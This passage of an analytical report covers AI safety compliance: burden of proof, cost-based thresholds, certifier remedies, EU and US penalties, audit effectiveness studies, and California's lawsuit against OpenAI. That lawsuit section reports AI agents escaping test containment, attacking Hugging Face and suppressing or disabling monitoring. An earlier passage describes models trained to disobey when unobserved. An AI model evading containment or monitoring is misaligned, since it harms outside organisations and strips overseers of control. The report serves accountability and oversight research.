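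Under affirmative safety, the fictional developer could not release its model until it had evidence about biological misuse, whereas under Anthropic's draft the same missing evaluation would prevent the government from blocking the model. Who bears the burden of proof can therefore matter more than how strong the evidence must be. Some of the European presumptions for product liability shift that burden similarly, but only after someone has been harmed.

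A developer could show that a model is safe with evidence about its behaviour, internal workings or training, along with evidence about the company's security, culture and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues describe a demanding test of the tools for examining a model's internal workings. Testers train some models to follow instructions and others to disregard instructions when nobody seems to be watching. They then choose situations in which both kinds of model produce identical outputs, and the developer must tell the two kinds apart by examining only their internal workings.

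The main objection is that no developer can currently demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. Even if assessors could measure the risk in independent trials, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, according to the sampling shortcut. The risk of a biological attack cannot be measured that way. The proposed limits also do not specify a period, such as a year or a model's lifetime. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. If regulators enforced the strictest limits literally, they would probably have to ban every frontier model.

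A regulator could keep the burden of proof on the developer but accept less precise evidence, such as a passed evaluation of the released version and an outside review. The fictional developer would still fail until it ran the missing evaluation, which it could do in days or weeks.

### A threshold based on the cost of mistakes

The evidence needed to block a model should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model would cause a serious failure, B the cost of wrongly blocking a safe model, and C the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

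blocking: (1 − p) × B

clearing: p × C

Blocking is better when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (B + C)

In the earlier example, the fictional developer's model had a 5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that delaying a safe model until the evaluation is complete would cost $100 million, and that releasing a dangerous one would cause $5 billion of harm on average. The threshold is 100 / 5,100, or about 2%. The expected cost is $95 million for delay and $250 million for immediate release, so the developer should wait. If the model then passes the evaluation, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.2%, below the threshold, so the developer can release it.

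The formula assumes that blocking prevents all the harm, but with the earlier figures, the evaluation would stop only 72% of dangerous releases. Multiplying C by 0.72 raises the threshold to about 2.7%, so the developer should still wait.

Both costs are open to dispute, and the threshold changes dramatically with them:

| Assumption | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% |
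| A delay would let a rival take the market, and the harm would be limited | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| A dangerous release could start a pandemic | $100 million | $1 trillion | 0.01% |

The 50% in the second row is the balance of probabilities, which makes sense when the two mistakes are equally bad. That is a reasonable assumption when two companies dispute a debt, but a poor one for biological weapons. At the other extreme, if a delay would cost $100 million, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense only if a dangerous release would cost about $10 trillion.

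The parties dispute B and C partly because different people bear them. The developer pays most of the cost of a delay and can estimate it from its sales forecasts. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people with no part in the decision, and there is no record of such disasters to estimate it from. Developers may also include in B the benefits that users lose and the danger that a government will misuse its power, while their critics include in C harms that no payment could repair. If Calvin's reading of Anthropic's draft is right, the judge would have an explicit instruction to consider part of B but none to consider C, which would tend to raise the threshold.

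Lawmakers can reduce disagreement about how sure an assessor must be by making orders less burdensome for developers. A two-week order burdens a developer much less than one with no end date, so a regulator can justify it on weaker evidence. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this logic, requiring only a preliminary determination for the provisional order but a written finding for the longer one.

Auditors can apply the same reasoning to their own decisions. A 5% chance that the fictional developer tested the wrong version is enough to justify requesting the evaluation log, because an unnecessary request would waste only an hour of an engineer's time. The auditor would need far stronger evidence before reporting that a manager had forged the log, since a false accusation could end the manager's career.

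## What follows a finding: repair, suspension and penalties

When a certifier grades the fictional developer's skipped evaluation as a major nonconformity, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to make the developer analyse the cause and describe, by a set deadline, the correction and corrective action it has taken or plans to take. The certifier then reviews the response and checks whether those actions worked.

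### From finding to certificate

In the fictional case, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The developer analyses the cause. It finds that training ended the day before launch although the evaluation takes three days, and that the release system accepted any biological-misuse report, whichever version of the model it covered.
2. The developer makes the correction by running the evaluation on the released version.
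3. The developer takes corrective action. Training must now end a week before launch, and the release system rejects a report whose model identifier does not match the model awaiting release.
4. The certifier verifies both. It reads the new report and asks staff to try to release a dummy model that has no report.

A poor analysis of the cause usually leads to a poor corrective action. If the developer had blamed human error, it would probably have reminded staff of the rule, and the next launch would have put the same people under the same pressure. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to look for similar nonconformities elsewhere. If the same release system handled cybersecurity evaluations, the developer should check whether those evaluations also covered the right versions.

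Certifiers may not suggest solutions, so the certifier can reject a weak response but cannot write a better one. It may explain its finding, for example by pointing out that the release system accepted a report on the wrong version, but the developer itself has to come up with the identifier check.

All four steps must be complete before a client with a major finding gets its certificate. The certifier can let the repair of a minor finding wait until the next surveillance audit, which may be a year away.

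If the certifier cannot verify the repair of a major finding within six months of the last day of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. The limit makes sense for AI developers, because a company may have released several models in six months. But a release check is hard to verify if the developer releases nothing in that time. Testing with the dummy model helps only partly, since it tests the software and not whether managers will override it before an important launch.

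### Suspension, withdrawal and appeal

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to suspend a certificate if, for example, the client has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or does not allow audits as often as required. A client can also ask for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which in most cases lasts no more than six months. If the client resolves the problem, the certifier restores the certificate. Otherwise, the certifier withdraws it or reduces its scope.

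"Persistently or seriously" leaves room for judgement. A certifier would probably not suspend the fictional developer for a first lapse that was repaired within weeks. If the developer skipped the evaluation again after reporting that it had fixed the cause, the certifier would have a strong case for suspension, because the corrective action would have failed.

Reducing a certificate's scope removes from it the parts of the business that fail the requirements. If the developer also sold software for reading X-rays, the certifier could leave that business certified and exclude the general-purpose model. This is fair to customers of the X-ray software, but the model's customers might not notice that the certificate no longer covers it. The developer must change any advertising that still implies the wider scope. It should not be able to keep the model in scope and exclude only biological evaluations,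 since the scope has to cover the significant risks of the systems in it.

Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the certifier must itself retain the authority to suspend, restore or withdraw a certificate. The certifier also handles any appeal by the developer, using people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the appeals team to understand AI as well as auditing. For example, the fictional developer might argue that its last weeks of training could not have taught the model any biology, a claim that would be hard to judge without an understanding of AI.

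Losing the certificate would not stop the developer from selling its model, because ISO/IEC 42001 gives a certifier no power over products. The developer might still lose customers whose contracts require certification.

### Whether a late test cures a skipped one

Suppose the developer runs the missed evaluation three months after release and the model passes. The developer now has a report on the right version, which fills the gap in its records, provided the report gives the actual test date. Backdating it would turn an omission into a false record. Even a correctly dated report does not remove the finding, because the framework required the evaluation before release.

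The late pass also helps establish whether the release put people at risk. On the earlier figures, it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%, as a timely pass would have. If the model fails, the developer should restrict or withdraw it, search the usage logs from those three months for suspicious biology questions, and warn the authorities if it finds any.

Late testing allows harm in the period before the test. In the earlier example of 2,000 releases, timely evaluations would have stopped 72 dangerous models. If the developer ran every evaluation three months late and acted on the results in the same way, it would stop the same 72 models, but only after a combined 216 months of public use (72 × 3). If a model normally stays on sale for a year and misuse is spread evenly over that time, late testing would prevent three-quarters of the harm that timely testing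 would. If the developer had published the weights, late testing might prevent almost none of it, because users would keep their copies.

Passing a late test does not stop the developer from releasing its next model in the same way, perhaps with more confidence because it got away with the first lapse. An auditor should therefore close the finding only when the release procedure has changed, even if the late result is reassuring.

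Some steps are much harder to make up for than an evaluation:

| Missing step | What the developer can still do | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model it has kept | Run nearly the same test | Protection between release and test |
| Monitoring of AI agents at work | Monitor from now on, and search any other logs | The chance to stop a past action, and perhaps any record of it |
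| Board approval before a release | Ask the board whether to withdraw the model | A decision made before customers depended on the model |
| Written report of a test that staff did run | Rebuild the report from the raw results | Details that nobody saved |

Failing to monitor AI agents is especially serious because it can leave the developer unaware of the consequences. The developer may not know which days, systems or outside organisations to investigate, whereas one that skipped an evaluation at least knows which model to test.

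### Whether the next release should wait

Homewood and colleagues list three ways a company could respond to a review that finds it has not followed its safety framework. It can continue without delay, delay certain development or deployment actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. Under their minimalist approach, the company delays nothing. Under both their more ambitious approach and their comprehensive approach, it delays those actions only until it complies in key areas.

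Suppose the fictional developer's framework has 40 commitments and the developer has an independent 97% chance of meeting each. It would meet all 40 only 30% of the time (0.97^40), so a rule requiring full compliance before release would delay seven releases in ten, many of them for minor lapses such as late meeting minutes. If only five commitments were key, the developer would meet all five 86% of the time, and a rule covering only those would delay about one release in seven. Reviewers might also hesitate to record small omissions if each one could delay a release.

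After a clerical lapse, it is reasonable to let the developer release new models without delay. After a skipped biological evaluation, this would let it release another model through a procedure that has just failed. Delaying releases until problems in key areas are fixed is the best of the three options, but only if the company names those areas before the review. Otherwise, it could leave out whichever commitment it had broken.

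The effect of delaying a release depends on when the review happens. Homewood and colleagues' two stronger approaches schedule a review every 12 months. An annual review would usually find the fictional developer's omission after the release, when a delay could affect only the next model. A review before each major release could allow the untested model to be held back, but the developer would have to pay for more reviews.

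The developer has to decide what to do with the model already in use while the missing evaluation runs. It could return customers to the previous version or block biology questions for a few days. Either would disrupt customers much less than a long withdrawal, and the developer could undo it if the model passed.

OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, and the pause ended on 1 October. These dates come from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's legal complaint. Whether six days was enough depends on what OpenAI repaired in that time. Under the approach Homewood and colleagues describe, training would have resumed when the company complied in the relevant areas.

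### What EU authorities can order

Article 44 of the EU AI Act gives notified bodies a duty similar to a certifier's. If a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, in proportion to the failure, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. Losing this certificate matters more than losing one under ISO/IEC 42001, because a provider that needs it cannot lawfully market the system without it. But few high-risk systems need a notified body's assessment, so most will not have this certificate.

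Article 20 of the EU AI Act puts the first duty on the provider. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means that systems customers already have are returned, taken out of service or disabled.

A national authority that orders correction, withdrawal or recall under Article 79 can give the provider at most 15 working days to comply. A provider that does nothing faces a national ban or restriction. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take similar steps.

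Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applicants' CVs and never tested whether it unfairly rejects women. Fifteen working days might be enough to run the test. If the software failed, the company would probably need longer to retrain it and would have to withdraw it in the meantime. The authorities cannot use these powers to enforce the high-risk duties until those duties apply, which for recruitment software will be in December 2027.

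For general-purpose models, the Commission already has powers of its own. As the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to do any of the following where necessary and appropriate:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, copyright and authorised representatives in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the AI Office's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
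- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

This list does not clearly cover a skipped safety evaluation. The first power does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the second applies only after an evaluation has raised concern. If Article 55 covered the fictional developer's model, the AI Office might have to do its own evaluation before it could ask for mitigation. The Commission could also fine the developer for breaching Article 55, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

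### Fines for the breach and for hiding it

The Act sets each maximum fine as a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower of the two.

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% | National authorities or courts |
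| Breach of a provider's duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | National authorities or courts |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a notified body or national authority | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities or courts |
| General-purpose models: breach of a duty, misleading or missing answers, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a measure under Article 93 | €15 million or 3% | European Commission |

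The third row gives a provider of high-risk systems a reason to conceal a breach. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for failing to test its product, but only up to €100 million for giving a misleading answer about the test. The authority could penalise both if it discovered them, but a provider that expected the lie to succeed might take the risk. For general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a breach and for hiding it.

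Running a required safety test late can reduce the fine, though the developer has still broken the rule. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what the company did to limit the harm, and how far it cooperated. A developer that found its own omission, reported it and tested the model at once should therefore pay less than one that waited for the authorities to ask.

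### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 makes a broken safety framework a legal violation. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Besides publishing and following a framework, these companies must:

- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk;
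- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework.

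Only the attorney general can seek penalties. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. If the fictional developer were large enough, it could face one penalty for skipping the evaluation. It could face another for publicly stating that it had tested the released version, unless it had made that statement reasonably and in good faith.

The maximum penalty is low compared with what an omission can save. In the earlier example, waiting for the evaluation would have cost the developer $100 million, and two certain penalties of $1 million each would come to 2% of that. Under the EU's rules, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be about three times the cost of delay, treating euros and dollars as equal. A company that cared only about money would then wait only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance of the full fine.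 Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost in both places, and for a large developer in California they probably matter more than the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

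Neither law requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A company could comply with the disclosure rule by reporting that no outsider was involved. State officials therefore depend heavily on incident reports, employees and the company's own publications to learn that a required test is missing.

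### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

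The safeguards OpenAI allegedly lacked were mainly containment and monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also claims that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

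The state also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out protections while it trains and tests models. That allegation is weaker on its own, because developers need to test models without safeguards to find out what the models can do. But removing protections makes the barriers and monitoring around a model more important, and the state's case is strongest on those.

Bonta relies on two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California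 argues on this ground that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

To show deception, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, much as a compliance reviewer would. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and Headwaters Wire reports that these included the Preparedness Framework's call for continuous, robust monitoring. A nuisance claim does not require a written promise, so it could also apply to a developer that had never published a framework. If the nuisance claim succeeds, vague commitments will give developers less protection.

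The complaint's title page cites these two grounds and not SB 53, possibly because SB 53 provides for limited civil penalties, whereas the state wants a judge to change how OpenAI works.

### Evidence from OpenAI's own reports

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. In a report of 26 August, the company acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered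 important.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the public could not judge the seriousness of incidents it did not know about.

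Other developers might conclude from the case that they should publish less. Mandatory reporting could counter that temptation, but SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report all 80 incidents. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

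The state says it still lacks much of the evidence, although it served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the lawsuit may help the state just by giving it access to the court's procedures for obtaining documents.

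### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. Such orders could work like corrective action, for example by requiring monitoring that can stop an agent during a test and an independent check that the monitoring works. OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, but a court order would make such changes enforceable.

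California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so the total penalty depends mainly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they would owe $5 billion.

The state also wants restitution of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. In principle, disgorgement is a good remedy for skipped safety work because it removes the reward for saving time. But the state would have to connect particular profits to the missing safeguards, which would be difficult here because one of the two models in the July attack was unreleased and had no sales of its own.

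OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

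NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems broke into places they should not have. These incidents support OpenAI's argument that the technical problem is hard, and they could help the company if the court asks which safeguards were feasible. They are a much weaker answer to the deception claim, because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate.

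Four nonprofits had already sued a wider group of companies on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law and must show that they themselves lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

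No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance.

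## How well audits catch omissions, and who checks the auditors

A regulator can fine a developer, and a certifier can require a fix, only after someone finds the omission. In New York City, two public bodies checked the same 32 companies for compliance with the city's law on hiring algorithms. One found a single problem, and the other found at least 17.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced this law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one issue of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential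 issues in the same audits.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Their firm, DCI, sells such audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Better access probably does not explain the gap, because both reviews covered the same published documents. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but its staff did not use the workbook or consult the office.

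The Comptroller's 17 issues are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate them all fully. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. If many were not violations, its rate was higher. Neither review shows how many problems both agencies missed.

The 32 companies were also unusually visible. They came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published bias audits, so all of them had already met the law's most obvious requirement. The comparison therefore gives no information about employers that publish no audit, which were the great majority in *Null Compliance*.

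The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one case the caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is very weak evidence when most complaints do not reach it.

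The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, where appropriate. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, although the Comptroller concluded, contrary to some earlier accounts, that the law allows this. The reforms should therefore do much more to improve checks on employers that publish an audit than to find employers that don't.

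The department has since gained money, staff and technical capabilities, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). More staff should mean more investigations, but investigators who don't open the workbook will miss many of the same problems.

### Language models as assessors

Language models could read far more documents than a small enforcement team. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested how closely such models match legal experts when they judge technical documentation against the EU AI Act. Hardly any real documentation of this kind is public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems in three steps:

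1. The model described a system for one of eight uses, such as credit scoring, hiring or exam proctoring.
2. It received one article of the Act and wrote a "compliance profile", which set out whether and how the system would breach that article. The five articles in the test cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It wrote an excerpt of the provider's documentation to fit the profile.

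The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Shorter prompts had produced violations that were far too obvious, so the researchers refined the instructions with some of the legal experts. The experts later gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5.

Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, judged the excerpts, and three of them scored each one from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider that too low for strong conclusions. One expert tended to score low and another high, and excluding those two raises alpha to 0.786. On one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

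The experts gave 240 of their 360 scores to excerpts that the researchers had steered towards a breach, but only 141 of the 360 were a 1 or 2, the scores that mark an excerpt as probably non-compliant. At least 99 of the 240 scores (41%) therefore did not mark the excerpt that way. Either GPT-4.1 mini often failed to write the planned breach into the text, or the experts often missed it. If the experts missed it, a language model that imitates them perfectly will miss it too.

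The researchers compared ten models' scores with the median expert score for each excerpt. The table shows four of the models. Weighted kappa is another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average lean (plus means more lenient than the experts) | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
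| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and stricter on only 1.7%. Leniency is the worse fault when looking for omissions, because a missed breach may reach the market, while a false alarm takes up some of an assessor's time. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its leniency fell but its other three scores got worse.

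These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model's assessments of documents match lawyers' assessments. If the fictional developer's documentation stated that staff had evaluated the final version, a language model given only that documentation would have no evidence to the contrary.

A more promising use is comparing records. An auditor could give a language model every evaluation report and release record, ask it to list the releases whose model identifier appears in no report, and have a human check each item on the list. This would find the fictional developer's omission even among thousands of releases, where a human auditor would have to sample. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might write documentation to please an automated assessor, but identifiers generated by a computer system would be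 much harder to tailor in this way.

### What happens when someone else pays the auditor

An assessor may also notice an omission and leave it out of the report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a randomised experiment they ran on this problem in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. The auditor is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the plant's pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and reporting readings for them anyway.

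The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
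- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each system. The honesty of the reports therefore depended on the terms of the work as well as on the firm.

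Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution. In a survey about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because re-checks do little if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

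Gujarat's existing safeguards did not prevent the false readings, probably because hardly anyone checked the readings. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

The reform also did not get more plants to submit an audit. Each year, about 30% of plants under the reformed system submitted none, a share similar to that of the other plants. Some of them disputed that the rule applied to them, as many New York employers did. Better incentives for auditors improve the audits that take place, but a regulator still has to find the companies that never commission one.

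### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses and pays its assessor creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat plant that chose and paid its pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors, and AI assessments clearly differ from pollution audits. A second team can measure a plant's pollution again with the same equipment, while AI assessors often have to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, whereas the White House accord has no penalties.

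Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified assessors, and some may lack the security arrangements or expertise needed to assess a given developer. Central payment is more practical: the companies that signed the accord could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could choose each company's assessor from those able to do the work.

Re-checks probably carry over best, because a developer can keep its logs and a copy of each model so that a second assessor can repeat the work later. Re-checking a 20% sample catches habitual misreporting more reliably than a single lapse. If an auditor wrongly passed five controls, re-checkers who tested a random 20% of controls would find at least one of the errors about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If the auditor wrongly passed only the fictional developer's biological evaluation, the re-checkers would miss the error 80% of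 the time. Re-checkers, like auditors, should therefore not rely on sampling for evaluations of severe risks.

### Rules for certifiers

Certifiers have much more detailed rules on independence than other AI assessors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, in the clauses that NABCB reproduces, mostly restrict what else a certifier may do for its clients:

- It may not advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management.
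- It may not carry out the client's internal audits, or get around this ban by calling them inspections or assessments.
- It should normally keep any employee who advised the client away from the client's certification for two years afterwards.
- It should normally wait two years before certifying a client that received advice from a related company.
- It may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultancy.

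These rules prevent certifiers from checking their own advice. A consultant who designed the fictional developer's release procedure would have a reason to overlook that it omits a check of the model's version. A two-year cooling-off period is reasonable for a procedure that changes often, but it may be too short if the consultant's design is still in use.

As a further protection, people other than the auditors decide on the certificate, so an auditor who has grown friendly with a client cannot issue it alone. But these decision-makers work for the same certifier and will rarely notice an omission that the auditors did not report.

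Accreditation adds an outside check on the certifier. In the documentation review, the certifier enters the procedure that meets each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark whether it complies. This review would expose a certifier that had no cooling-off rule, but not one that ignored its own rule. An accreditation body could learn more by sending a second team to repeat part of a few randomly chosen audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

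All these rules let the client choose and pay its certifier. The certifier must evaluate its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. This requirement is worthwhile, but a certifier that depends on one large client has a strong incentive to conclude that the pressure is tolerable.

### When a certifier can be liable

The threat of a lawsuit could counteract commercial pressure. In Europe's best-known case on certifier liability, a French manufacturer of breast implants had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the manufacturer's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality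 standards.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer had not used an approved silicone. The manufacturer was insolvent, so TÜV Rheinland was one of the few parties that could still pay.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that the medical devices directive then in force did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. However, a notified body had to act with all due diligence and had a "duty to be alert". Once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, including checking whether the manufacturer followed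 its approved quality system and whether the certificate could stand.

The court also held that notified bodies' role in the procedure is to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law. National courts had already disagreed about liability. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, while every German court that had dealt with such a case by 2015 had rejected liability.

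The Schmitt ruling does not directly interpret the EU AI Act, but the Act gives notified bodies a similar role, including a duty to suspend or withdraw certificates. Suppose a notified body assesses a face-recognition system and sees that the accuracy report is dated two weeks before the final round of training. By analogy with Schmitt, before issuing a certificate it would have to find out whether anyone had tested the final version, for example by requesting the test logs or requiring a new test.

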